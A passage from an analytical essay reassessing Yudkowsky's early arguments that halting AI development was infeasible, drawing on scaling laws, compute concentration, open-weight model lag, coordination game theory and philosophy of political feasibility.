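The evidence about data was newer. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft published *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* in July 2001, a few weeks after Yudkowsky's work came out. They trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle". Researchers on this problem had typically used about a million words of text. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and accuracy was still rising at that size. They suggested that the field might do better to spend money on collecting text than on refining algorithms. In 2001 this was a result about one narrow task, and few readers would have connected it with general intelligence, even if it now looks like an early scaling law.

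Two other texts often cited as early warnings appeared after Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a great deal of data outperform elaborate models with less. At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who cofounded the AI company DeepMind the next year, wrote on his blog that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in about 2025. His average estimate was 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. In a 2023 interview, he said he formed this view after reading Kurzweil in about 2001 and concluding that algorithms able to use growing computing power and data would become more valuable. His recollection may well be accurate, but he gave it after the forecast had begun to look good, so the blog post is better evidence of what one well-informed person believed in 2009.

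The clearest statements of the scaling paradigm came much too late to bear on the dismissals of the 2000s. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing power work best in the end. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, fell with training compute C roughly as L ∝ C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and this held over many orders of magnitude. A company with this formula could justify spending $100 million on a single training run, but nobody had it in the 2000s. Even now the formula has limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it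 does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do.

Concentration was much harder to foresee, and the best-known forecasters of AI hardware expected the opposite. Kurzweil's charts showed how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Moravec argued in the 1998 paper that AI would not come from supercomputers, because nobody would use a rare machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human when there were already plenty of humans. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines capable of about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he expected in the 2020s.

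Moravec was about right on the hardware, since a good gaming card now reaches the speed he thought a mind would need. His mistake was to estimate the computing power needed to run a mind rather than to train one. A child takes twenty years to become an adult, so a company that wants the same amount of learning in three months needs 80 times as many machines, even if they learn as efficiently as a child. Present-day AI also needs far more examples than any child does. A reader in 2001 could have done this calculation, and Alan Turing had already proposed in 1950 that programmers build a "child machine" and educate it. But Yudkowsky expected people to design an AI's mind in detail, and the calculation would do little to persuade someone who thinks design is the bottleneck.

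Some signs besides Hibbard's remark pointed to concentration. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb in the chip industry, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. By 2001 a leading factory cost $2 billion or more, so it was reasonable to expect fewer and fewer companies to build them. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described language models for translation trained on up to two trillion words, with computing resources that hardly any university could match. Other signs pointed the opposite way. Personal computers had been displacing large ones for twenty years, and SETI@home, which began in 1999, used millions of volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for alien life. Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that the total power of networked computers was growing even faster than that of single chips.

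In 2001, a careful reader might have given an expensive, concentrated route to AI a one-in-five chance, and by 2008 perhaps one in three. These numbers are guesses, and half or double would also be defensible, but a number close to zero would be difficult to defend.

Nobody needed a forecast to see that concentrated computing power might be open to inspection. The United States had restricted exports of powerful computers for decades, and by the 1990s it set the limits in operations per second, much as Scher and colleagues now propose to do for training runs. In 2001 anyone could have asked whether similar controls would work for AI. The history of those controls also supports Yudkowsky's doubts. He wrote in 2008 that yesterday's supercomputer becomes tomorrow's laptop, and by then governments had already had to keep raising the limits as ordinary products overtook them. In 1999 Apple ran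 an advertisement boasting that its new desktop computer counted as a weapon under the export rules.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* overlooked the option of controlling chip factories when it dismissed halting Moore's law as equivalent to "a planetwide shift away from computing technology". Controlling a modest number of extremely expensive plants at known locations could slow the growth of computing power without requiring anyone to give up a computer. This would have been harder to arrange in 2001, when there were more of these plants than now, in more countries and under more owners. But the paper could have considered the option using facts reported in the business press.

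"Nobody could have known" is only partly an excuse. Cheap hardware was a sensible central forecast in 2001, and experts with no stake in the Singularity Institute shared it. Yudkowsky's mistake was to conclude from this forecast that relinquishment was nearly impossible, without asking what would follow if the forecast was wrong, even though his own list of factors included the possibility that money would matter more than talent.

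### Whether the claim has failed or is only late

The lone hacker of 2026 cannot train a frontier model but can download one that is almost as good. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with a score matching that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

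Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models. Anthropic evidently did, since the figures in 机器之心's article show that by September it had an internal model that outscored the best Claude model on sale in December.

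A lag of three months, or even ten, did not arise in the way Yudkowsky described, though it seems to vindicate him. He expected cheap computers to let more and more people build AI, whereas here a large company builds the model and gives copies away. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources", according to the AI newsletter Interconnects, but it still has far more than a hobbyist. Inspectors who could find and stop the large training runs would also prevent the open-weight models that come from them. Once a dangerous model is public, however, inspecting data centres would do little good. This makes it important to start a ban early, and it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's old view that such controls were hardly worth having.

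The decline in the computing power needed for training is better evidence for the original claim. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. They acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. This is the cheap-hardware claim again, except that it relies mostly on better algorithms, whereas Yudkowsky's version relied on better chips.

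The threefold rate allows a rough estimate of the delay. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take 10²⁶/3ᵗ after t years. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty would leave unmonitored, can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. They would be enough after a little under six years, and a single H100 after about eight.

The trend may be slower for small builders. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. At that rate, the 16 chips would need about ten years and the single chip about fourteen. The trend is probably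 slower for small builders because many improvements help little in small runs and more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

These estimates are for today's capabilities and assume that research continues as before. A treaty that actually restricted research would lengthen the delay, while a single breakthrough could shorten it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The price of using AI is falling much faster than the cost of training it, which helps people who already have a model but does little for someone trying to build one. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since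 2023.

backslashN called McCandlish's figure of 10²⁶ "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. It is bad news for laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which 机器之心 says apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, because companies can now make leading models below that level. It matters less for MIRI's treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower. At a threefold improvement each year, that limit would have to come down after a little over four years.

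Some researchers go further and argue that superintelligence needs new ideas but hardly any more computing power. Their best evidence is the human brain. On Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, thirty years of human experience amounts to about 10²³ operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in six months. Someone who discovered how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person could train it on chips that MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep outside monitored facilities. A run of that size would legally need approval, but inspectors would be unlikely to notice an undeclared one. However, estimates of the brain's power differ by factors of a thousand or more, and the thirty-year figure leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before a child begins to learn. Finding the right algorithm might also take years of experiments on the large clusters that the treaty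 would monitor. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a method that needs far less computing power succeeded.

The cheap-hardware claim has failed as a forecast of who could build the most capable AI in the first quarter of this century. Its long-run version, that a ban enforced through hardware will eventually leak, is still plausible. The calculations above suggest a delay of five to fifteen years for AI as capable as today's if research continues, and longer if it doesn't. Yudkowsky wanted a ban to hold forever, and by that standard a late leak is as bad as an early one. But a government that only wants time for safety research would find a ten-year delay very valuable.

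### What knowledge of scaling would have changed in 2001

Suppose Yudkowsky had reliably learned in June 2001 that the most capable AI of 2026 would come from training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, on tens of thousands of specialized chips from a handful of factories, but had learned nothing about politics. How many of his six claims would he have had to revise?

The cheap-hardware claim would change most directly. He could still have argued that a lone hacker would eventually be able to build AI, but he would have had to say when, and to explain why governments should not use the time before then.

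The claim about time would weaken too. The fastest supercomputer of June 2001, ASCI White, did about 7 × 10¹² operations a second and would have needed more than 400,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in four months would take a machine over a million times as fast, or about 20 doublings. The record had been doubling roughly every 14 months since 1993, so he could have calculated that such a machine would arrive in the mid-2020s. The institute's own best guess for its AI was 2008 or 2010. A political movement that started in 2001 would have had more than two decades, and he later said such movements need decades.

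His comparative claim would have been hard to defend. A charity raising a few thousand dollars a month in 2004 could not hope to win a contest that cost $100 million to enter. The institute could still have developed a theory of Friendly AI and tried to persuade whoever had the money to use it. But that plan requires influencing powerful organisations, which is also what makes a ban difficult, so Friendly AI would have lost much of the advantage of being a project that a small group could complete alone.

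The wrong-hands claim would still partly hold. A terrorist group or a secretive sect would no longer be a likely winner, because it would have to hide a power supply large enough for a town. A hostile government could hide one more easily. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Knowledge of chips also would not affect his argument that a campaign against AI would make researchers less willing to listen to a theory of Friendliness.

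He could have kept the premise that a ban must be unanimous because one defector is enough for disaster, while greatly reducing the number of possible defectors. A ban would need perhaps a few dozen companies and governments to comply, and the strongest could compel the others. It would still need all of them, for as long as the hardware limit held.

The coordination claim would change least. Having fewer parties makes an agreement easier to imagine, and a ban requires less trust if inspectors can check it. But the parties that matter most would still be rival great powers, each with a strong motive to keep its own data centres running, and Yudkowsky could not have inferred from a fact about chips whether they would ever agree to stop.

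## Telling errors of reasoning from bad luck

Suppose two engineers each certify that a dam will stand for fifty years, and both dams burst after twenty. The first engineer left a zero off a load, a mistake any colleague would have found by redoing the sum. The second calculated everything correctly, but the steel had a flaw that no test of the day could detect. Only the first engineer made an error of reasoning, and the sum would still have been wrong if the dam had been built in a dry valley, where it might have lasted.

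Nobody has relinquished AI, so a bad argument for dismissing relinquishment may have led to a correct prediction by luck. A grader therefore has to look for mistakes in all the arguments, not only in those whose predictions failed.

### What a critic could have shown

A fault in an old judgment is an error of reasoning if a careful critic with the same information could have shown it at the time; merely suspecting it would not be enough. In 2003, Hibbard expected advanced AI to run on enormously expensive computers, but he could not have shown that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect cheap ones. The forecast of cheap hardware was sensible, and the error was to rely on it so heavily.

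Five kinds of fault can meet this test, and a critic would expose each in a different way:

- An inference is invalid if its premises could be true and its conclusion false. The critic looks for a counterexample.
- A writer ignores evidence by leaving out a fact that was cheap to find and would have changed the conclusion. The critic produces the fact.
- Confidence goes beyond the evidence when a writer calls something impossible on grounds that only make it unlikely. The critic asks how often claims with similar support have turned out false.
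- A writer who considers too few options may choose the best of a bad list. The critic names a better one.
- A writer applies unequal standards by demanding proof from one plan and accepting hope from its rival. The critic swaps the plans and checks whether the argument still sounds reasonable.

### Excuses for failed forecasts

The test could be too lenient on forecasters, because almost anyone can say afterwards that the decisive event was unforeseeable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such excuses in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Experts whose forecasts failed seldom concluded that their theories were wrong. Some said they had been almost right. For example, those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have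 succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Others said that only the timing was off, or blamed an outside shock. Still others said that the conditions they had assumed never arose, that politics is too unpredictable to test any theory, or that they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overestimate an enemy than underestimate one.

Any of these explanations can be true. Tetlock was suspicious of them because experts used them so unevenly. Those who had been right rarely remarked that they had almost been wrong. Many experts had also said in advance how far they would change their minds if events went against them, and then changed their minds much less than they had said.

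People who defend the dismissals of relinquishment can use most of the excuses on the list. They can say that the prediction about lone hackers was almost right, because anyone can now download a model nearly as good as the best. They can also say that cheap hardware is merely late, or that ChatGPT was an outside shock. People who favour a halt have excuses too. They can say that a pause was close in 2023 and only needed a bolder government.

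One check is to compare the excuse of bad luck with how confident the original claim was. In 2001 nobody could have predicted that a chatbot would lead US senators to discuss human extinction in 2023. But something was quite likely to alarm the public about AI eventually, whether an accident, a war or an impressive product. Someone who had put the chance of a halt at 10% could fairly say that an unlikely shock had changed the odds. That excuse doesn't work for someone who called a halt impossible, because the claim ruled out every shock that might make one possible, foreseen or not.

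### One defector is enough, but when?

The best argument for the unanimity claim in 2001 was that nobody could rule out self-improvement so rapid that a single project could settle the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky also stated the right trade-off when he wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that giving up developing a technology makes sense only if a delay of "a few years" is worth having a non-compliant state or faction develop it first.

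The weak point is the "few years", for which he gave no argument. His later image of dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up has the same gap, because it shows that a ban will eventually fail but not when. Such a ban is useless only if somebody is likely to break it soon. If the chance that somebody breaks it is h each year, the chance that it survives n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 20%, a ban has about a 1% chance of lasting twenty years. With h at 2%, the chance is 67%, and the average wait before somebody breaks the ban is fifty years.

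In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) described this as a bad mental habit among people who worry about AI. They treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited, so they count a halt that can't last forever as lasting no time at all. Grace admitted that the diagnosis might be unfair, but it fits the 2001 argument fairly well. Yudkowsky thought that the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness did not depend on computing power, so by his own account, researchers could have used an extra thirty years to work on it.

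The premise that one defector is enough was therefore reasonable, but the step from "a ban will not last" to "a ban is not worth having" was invalid without an estimate of how long it would last. Yudkowsky may still accept the premise. According to one participant in the debate in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he now thinks we can at most hope to delay superintelligence by perhaps a decade or two, after which people would need another plan. If this is accurate, he has changed his mind about the value of a delay more than about whether humanity can give up AI for good.

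### World hunger and nuclear weapons

The coordination claim also had a strong case in 2001. There was no world government, AI was expected to bring profit and military power, and More and Kurzweil had both explained why competitors would not stop. Yudkowsky instead argued from humanity's lack of unity. He reasoned that if "we" could decide not to develop AI, "we" could end world hunger "a lot more easily", so our failure to end hunger showed that we could not forgo AI.

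This argument fails in two places. Governments in 2001 were putting far less effort into ending hunger than they would put into surviving, so hunger's persistence did not show that they were unable to end it. There is also little reason to think that ending hunger is the easier task. It requires governments to overcome poverty, war, bad harvests and corrupt officials in dozens of countries, and to keep doing so, while people can forgo a technology by not building it.

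Smallpox is a good counterexample, and it was in any encyclopedia in 2001. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. One missed outbreak could have started it spreading again, so health workers needed nearly every country to cooperate, including some at war. They succeeded while hundreds of millions of people were still hungry.

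Yudkowsky could have replied that nobody profits from smallpox, and that the Soviet Union went on producing the virus as a weapon, as Alibek had revealed in 1999. Those would be good replies, but they concern what countries stand to gain, not how united humanity is, so he would have had to abandon the hunger comparison to make them.

Grace used some simple game theory to show how much depends on incentives. Two sides each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone and survives takes the other side's ten units. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both sides lose everything they have. With that chance at 50%, the average results are as follows, with your own result first:

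| | They build | They hold back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| You hold back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

When the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other, so both can hold back without any special trust or solidarity, provided that each expects the other to do the same. Below 45%, each side does better by building whatever the other does, which is the familiar arms race. Above 90%, each side does better by holding back, even if the other builds.

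Grace stressed that the numbers were made up, and she also reported that in surveys the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, which would mean an arms race in this game. But extinction is surely worse than losing ten units. If it means losing a hundred, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Coordination therefore depends largely on how dangerous the builders think AI is. Anyone could have drawn this table in 2001, since game theorists had studied such problems for decades. Its lesson would have been only moderately encouraging then, because hardly any AI researchers thought their work could kill everyone.

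The nuclear comparison is less bad than it looks. Yudkowsky proposed complete nuclear disarmament as a test for people who wanted to halt Moore's law, not for people who wanted to ban AI. It was a fair reply to that proposal, because nuclear weapons have few civilian uses and computers have many, so a world that could not give up nuclear weapons was unlikely to give up better computers.

His mistake was to offer no suitable test for a ban on AI alone. Non-proliferation was the closer parallel, because it mostly requires countries not to acquire something they don't have. By 2001 nearly every country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had handed over the Soviet warheads on their territory. Full disarmament is much harder, since a state that secretly kept a few bombs could threaten all the states that had destroyed theirs. A reader shown only disarmament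 will conclude that countries cannot restrain themselves at all.

Nuclear non-proliferation would not have made Yudkowsky optimistic about a ban on AI. The treaty let five powers keep their weapons, and a ban that applied to everyone could not win their support that way. But the terms of a ban are negotiable too. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that better verification would let governments allow more uses of AI during a halt, because they could check that nobody was using the chips to develop more capable AI. In 2001 he assumed that humanity's unwillingness to cooperate was fixed. He had good reasons to doubt that a ban would succeed, but the hunger argument was invalid and he overlooked the most relevant evidence.

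### Whose hands were the wrong ones

The best argument for the wrong-hands claim is that a ban that only honest people obey leaves AI development to dishonest people. This argument was as good in 2001 as it is now. Yudkowsky also argued, more specifically, that researchers who had learned to think of AI as evil would not listen to a theory of how to make it friendly.

The claim requires the people who would obey a ban to be much more careful than the people who would break it. In 2001 Yudkowsky trusted the leading projects to handle Friendliness well. Yet Yudkowsky (2008) reported that the AI research community did not see Friendly AI as part of the problem. He feared that the field would develop powerful techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work. If he was right, the researchers who would obey a ban were careless too, and slowing them down would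 have been a benefit to weigh against the ban's harm.

A critic in 2001 could have asked how many AI laboratories had a plan for Friendliness, even though the 2008 chapter did not yet exist. Yudkowsky already knew enough to answer, since he complained that year that almost all discussion of the subject was about restraining AIs with something like Asimov's laws, an approach he thought worthless.

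Even if one side is clearly more careful, it isn't obvious that it should hurry. In one of Grace's models, your opponent spends everything on capability and nothing on safety, and is more likely than you to make bad use of a safe AI. Putting all your effort into safety would reduce your chance of building AI first from 50% to zero. But half of your safety work also benefits your opponent, and with the other numbers Grace chose, you do best to work only on safety and let the opponent win. If none of your safety work reached the opponent, you would gain nothing by doing this.

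In the model, Yudkowsky's worry about the spread of ideas matters more than his worry about who finishes first. He considered a kind of campaign that might do less harm to those ideas, run by a group that understood how AIs differ from humans and criticised the researchers instead of demonising the machines. Such a group would still slow Friendly AI relative to computing power but would not cripple the theory. He thought hoping for an anti-technology group with so much scientific knowledge and emotional maturity "verges on fantasy".

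This remark looks worse now that MIRI has become very similar to the group he described, but that is hindsight. He had some excuse in 2001, when activists were tearing up trial plots of genetically modified crops and the best-known recent critic of technology was the Unabomber.

But Yudkowsky had better examples available. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb organised in 1945 to campaign for control of it, and Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Joy himself was chief scientist of a large computer company. Yudkowsky may have excluded such people by writing of an "antitechnology" group, but people can campaign against one technology without disliking the others.

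Yudkowsky also overlooked the possibility of starting the group himself. He treated the quality of the campaign as something to predict rather than influence, though he had written at length about the misconceptions it would need to avoid and ran an institute that could have published the warnings. The danger in the wrong-hands claim was real, but he was overconfident about its size and failed to consider an obvious way to reduce it.

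### Whether there was time

The Singularity Institute expected its own project to produce AI by about 2010, and anyone with a similar timeline had reason to think a political movement would come too late. A critic could still have pointed out weaknesses in the claim that time was too short.

Some movements had won treaties in a decade or so. Campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and governments signed a treaty five years later. The ozone treaty took thirteen years from the first scientific warning in 1974. The landmine treaty is a mixed precedent, though, because the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and a ban on AI without them would be nearly worthless.

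The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. It treats the arrival of AI as a fixed deadline, but Yudkowsky expected bans to slow AI down, and a campaign that slows AI gives itself more time. A 2010 deadline would also have left a handful of researchers less than ten years to work out how to give a machine good values.

A defender who says that only the timing was off admits that the whole time claim was wrong, because that claim is only about timing. For most other forecasts, the same point would be at least a partial defence.

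### The comparison with Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's best argument for the comparative claim was that work on Friendly AI could do some good from the start, which is a serious advantage for a tiny charity.

He also used arithmetic to warn against panic. People who find all extinction risks equally unacceptable may prefer a 5% chance of eliminating the risk, with a 90% risk of extinction if that fails, to a flat 20% risk. The first option carries an overall risk of 85.5%, which is far worse.

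The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the 20% risk assumed for the rival plan. Let p be the chance that a ban succeeds, f the risk if it fails, and r the risk under the rival plan. The ban is the better bet if (1 − p)f is less than r. With f at 90% and r at 20%, the ban needs at least a 78% chance of success. With r at 85%, it needs only about a 6% chance. Yudkowsky meant his figures as an illustration and did not claim that Friendly AI would reduce the risk to 20%, but he needed some figure to conclude that Friendly AI was the better plan.

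If the institute failed to build a Friendly AI first, presumably someone else would build an unfriendly one. The risk under its plan was then (1 − q)f, where q is the chance that the plan would work, so the ban was the better bet if p was greater than q. A critic in 2001 could have asked Yudkowsky whether a worldwide ban was less likely than a small charity building the first superhuman AI and getting it right. Calling the ban nearly impossible doesn't show that it was the less likely of the two.

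In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that the plan to build Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew at the time. He mainly criticizes the plan as it stood around 2013, though he had begun to object in 2004. Some people who replied doubted that MIRI ever meant to build a world-altering AI itself. But in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it", though he allowed that another suitable project might build the AI.

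Dai gave five reasons against MIRI's plan to launch its own AI. MIRI intended to rely on its own controversial views about the nature of morality. A small team could not find every hidden safety problem, so it would either never dare to launch its AI or launch it recklessly. Success would give a few people power over the whole world, and most of the world would not have trusted them with that power if asked. The plan also predictably encouraged others to join the race and made it harder for those who wanted a pause to attract support.

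The objection about hidden problems passes the test most clearly. Dai compares the plan with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure and others have found it insecure years later. A good example was known by 2001. Needham and Schroeder published a protocol for proving identity over a network in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a way to break it in 1995. The protocol takes only a few lines to write down, and experts all over the world could study it. A small team that worked quickly and in secret on something vastly more complicated had no reason to be confident that it had missed nothing.

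The objection about morality is nearly as strong. Philosophers had disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years, so one team was unlikely to settle the matter on a deadline. *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, a 2013 post, made this argument from the record of past attempts to solve philosophical problems. Yudkowsky had seen the difficulty in 2001 and wanted to design an AI that would behave well even if all its programmers were wrong about morality. This was a sensible response, but the programmers would still have had to be right about how an AI should correct them.

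Dai's points about power and consent are partly moral judgments, and a reader may reject them without making an error of reasoning. Whether the plan encouraged a race is a question about its consequences. A critic in 2001 could have raised that question but could not have settled it.

The best reply to Dai is that a list of flaws does not show that a plan was wrong, because every alternative may have been worse. The participant who made this reply described it as a quarter devil's advocacy. An international AI project would have some of the same flaws, since it would have to choose a moral theory, might miss hidden problems, and would put a few people in a position to seize power. Another participant argued that a team could try to solve the problem and not build the AI if it failed.

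Both replies have some force, but the first defends the Friendly AI plan by assuming that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Since that assumes restraint is infeasible, the reply cannot also be a reason to dismiss restraint. The second reply works only if the team knows when it has failed, and Dai's point is that the team might not know.

Yudkowsky was more open to some alternatives than Dai's criticism suggests. In the 2008 chapter he discussed enhancing human intelligence at length and gave reasons to expect AI first. He then wrote that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and that he might switch jobs if a better route turned up. He expressed no such doubt about halting AI, which he called impossible in the next section.

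### Unequal standards

This difference supports Grace's main complaint, that people who worried about AI held restraint to a much stricter standard than technical work. In an imaginary conversation in her essay, people spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI and give up, but won't try to stop the dangerous kind because coordinating so many people would be too ambitious. Grace thought slowing AI down might also turn out to be a bad idea, and was most confident only that it deserved the same ambition as alignment.

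Grace's evidence was mostly her own experience of the AI safety community, which she called a one-person window, but readers can check her complaint against the documents. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* has about 150 pages on how to design a friendly mind and two on relinquishment. This is weak evidence by itself, since the book was about design. The treatment of obstacles is better evidence, because Yudkowsky proposed mechanisms to deal with the difficulties he found in Friendly AI but not with those he found in relinquishment.

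Yudkowsky wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt Moore's law to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test. A critic could equally have asked the institute to write a program with the common sense of a dog before claiming that it could build a mind wiser than any human. Yudkowsky would rightly have answered that nobody should have to finish an easier project before starting work on an important one, and supporters of restraint could have given the same answer. He also warned that wishful thinking could make a hopeless method of avoiding extinction look like a real chance, but he did not consider that this might apply to his own method.

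The dismissals can be partly defended because a few programmers can test a technical idea by themselves, while a political campaign needs many people and can do damage if it fails. That is a reason to fund Friendly AI first, but it didn't justify giving relinquishment only two pages when studying verification, treaties or export controls would have taken little more than a researcher's time.

### New facts or an old mistake

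MIRI (2024) announced its change of course without saying that its old view of restraint had been mistaken. It described the difficulties of an international halt as obvious, and said they were why it had until recently put much more hope in technical solutions. It changed its mind partly because technical progress had been disappointing, including its own 2017 research push, which it had already said had "largely failed". The other reason was that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

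MIRI gave several examples from 2023. GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

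These changes are real and can justify a new policy even if the old one was sensible. In the same announcement, MIRI freely admitted its founders' early mistake about intelligence and morality, so its silence about the old dismissals probably means it did not regard them as errors.

The second development is less of an excuse than the first, because MIRI could have looked into it sooner. For most of its history, MIRI had spoken mainly to technical audiences, so it had little evidence about how anyone else would react. Grace reported in 2022 that she had never had trouble discussing the risk with strangers, including Uber drivers before the pandemic. Her conversations are weak evidence of public opinion, and people in 2001 might well have laughed at the idea. But MIRI could have found out with some public talks or a small poll.

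MIRI's new plan also includes an option missing from the dismissals. If governments won't halt AI now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later if they decide to. Building one requires much less agreement than a ban, and its supporters don't have to predict whether governments will ever use it. A critic in 2001 could have proposed something similar, starting from the existing export controls on computers.

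MIRI's change of mind should not count for too much, because other people have looked at the same events and not changed theirs. In a recent online discussion with Dai, one commenter wrote of having believed since the early 1990s that no usefully long pause was feasible. The commenter still believes this, and has become more pessimistic about whether anyone could solve the problems even with a very long pause. These views are coherent. The commenter shares Yudkowsky's old pessimism about politics but not his old faith in a technical plan, so the failure of that plan gives the commenter no reason to reconsider.

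The commenter was also clearer than the writers of 2001 about what the claim covered, and accepted that a "tiny speed bump" was possible but not a pause long enough to help. But the commenter added that literally nobody, and no combination of people, could change this. That goes as far beyond the evidence as "impossible" did in 2001.

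## What a single history can show about feasibility

Yudkowsky called relinquishment impossible, but events since 2001 show only what people did, not what they could have done. Someone who has never finished a marathon may be too weak to run that far, or may never have entered one. The dismissals are similarly hard to test because no government has yet seriously tried to halt AI.

### Success, given that someone tries

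Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, imagined a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday instead of watching his daughter play hockey. They thought it would be a mistake to call his going infeasible, because nothing prevents him from going and it wouldn't be difficult. They also imagined someone with no medical training performing delicate brain surgery. Success is logically possible, but it would take an extraordinary fluke. They concluded that an action is feasible if a person who tried it would have a reasonable chance of succeeding, as the father would but the untrained surgeon would not.

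*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposed two tests, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes in full. An outcome fails the binary test if bringing it about would breach a hard constraint, a limit that nobody can ever overcome, such as a law of physics. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if someone who tried would be more likely to bring it about, given soft constraints such as money, institutions and culture, which people can sometimes change.

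AI relinquishment easily passes the binary test because no law of nature compels anyone to build AI, so the dispute has to be about degree. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, thought this was normal in politics, where a binary test excludes so little that it is nearly useless. She mentioned universal nuclear disarmament as a case where we do not know the answer and can only make "more or less educated guesses". Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objected that politicians ordinarily call things infeasible on economic or political grounds. Yudkowsky presumably used "impossible" in this looser way, but someone who uses the word like this should still be able to say roughly how small the chance is.

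Feasibility also changes with time. Lawford-Smith could not speak Portuguese, but she could enrol in a class, so speaking it later was feasible for her. Wiens makes a similar point about societies, which can become able to do more by investing their money and political will in better institutions. Governments in 2001 could not have inspected the world's AI projects, but they could have started training inspectors. Hamlin adds that people often judge feasibility relative to what they know. Space flight seemed infeasible in the early twentieth century, although the laws of physics allowed it even then. If governments halted AI in 2030, this would count heavily against the view that nobody could ever do it, but much less against the view that the governments of 2001 could not have done it with what they knew.

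### Who has to try

The chance of success also depends on who is trying, and it isn't obvious who that would be for a worldwide halt. Lawford-Smith imagined a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union could pick them all in time, but a person working alone could not. She would not count a crowd of unorganised individuals as an agent, because they have no way of deciding anything together. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, objects that many of the most important political questions are about whether such a crowd can become a more united group. Yudkowsky was asking a similar question about Joy's "we".

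Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, found a case where Brennan and Southwood's definition goes badly wrong. If everyone on Earth who is able to touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, nearly all of them would succeed. The definition therefore counts this as highly feasible, and more so than a football team's plan for scoring a goal. That seems odd, because nobody could get billions of people to join in.

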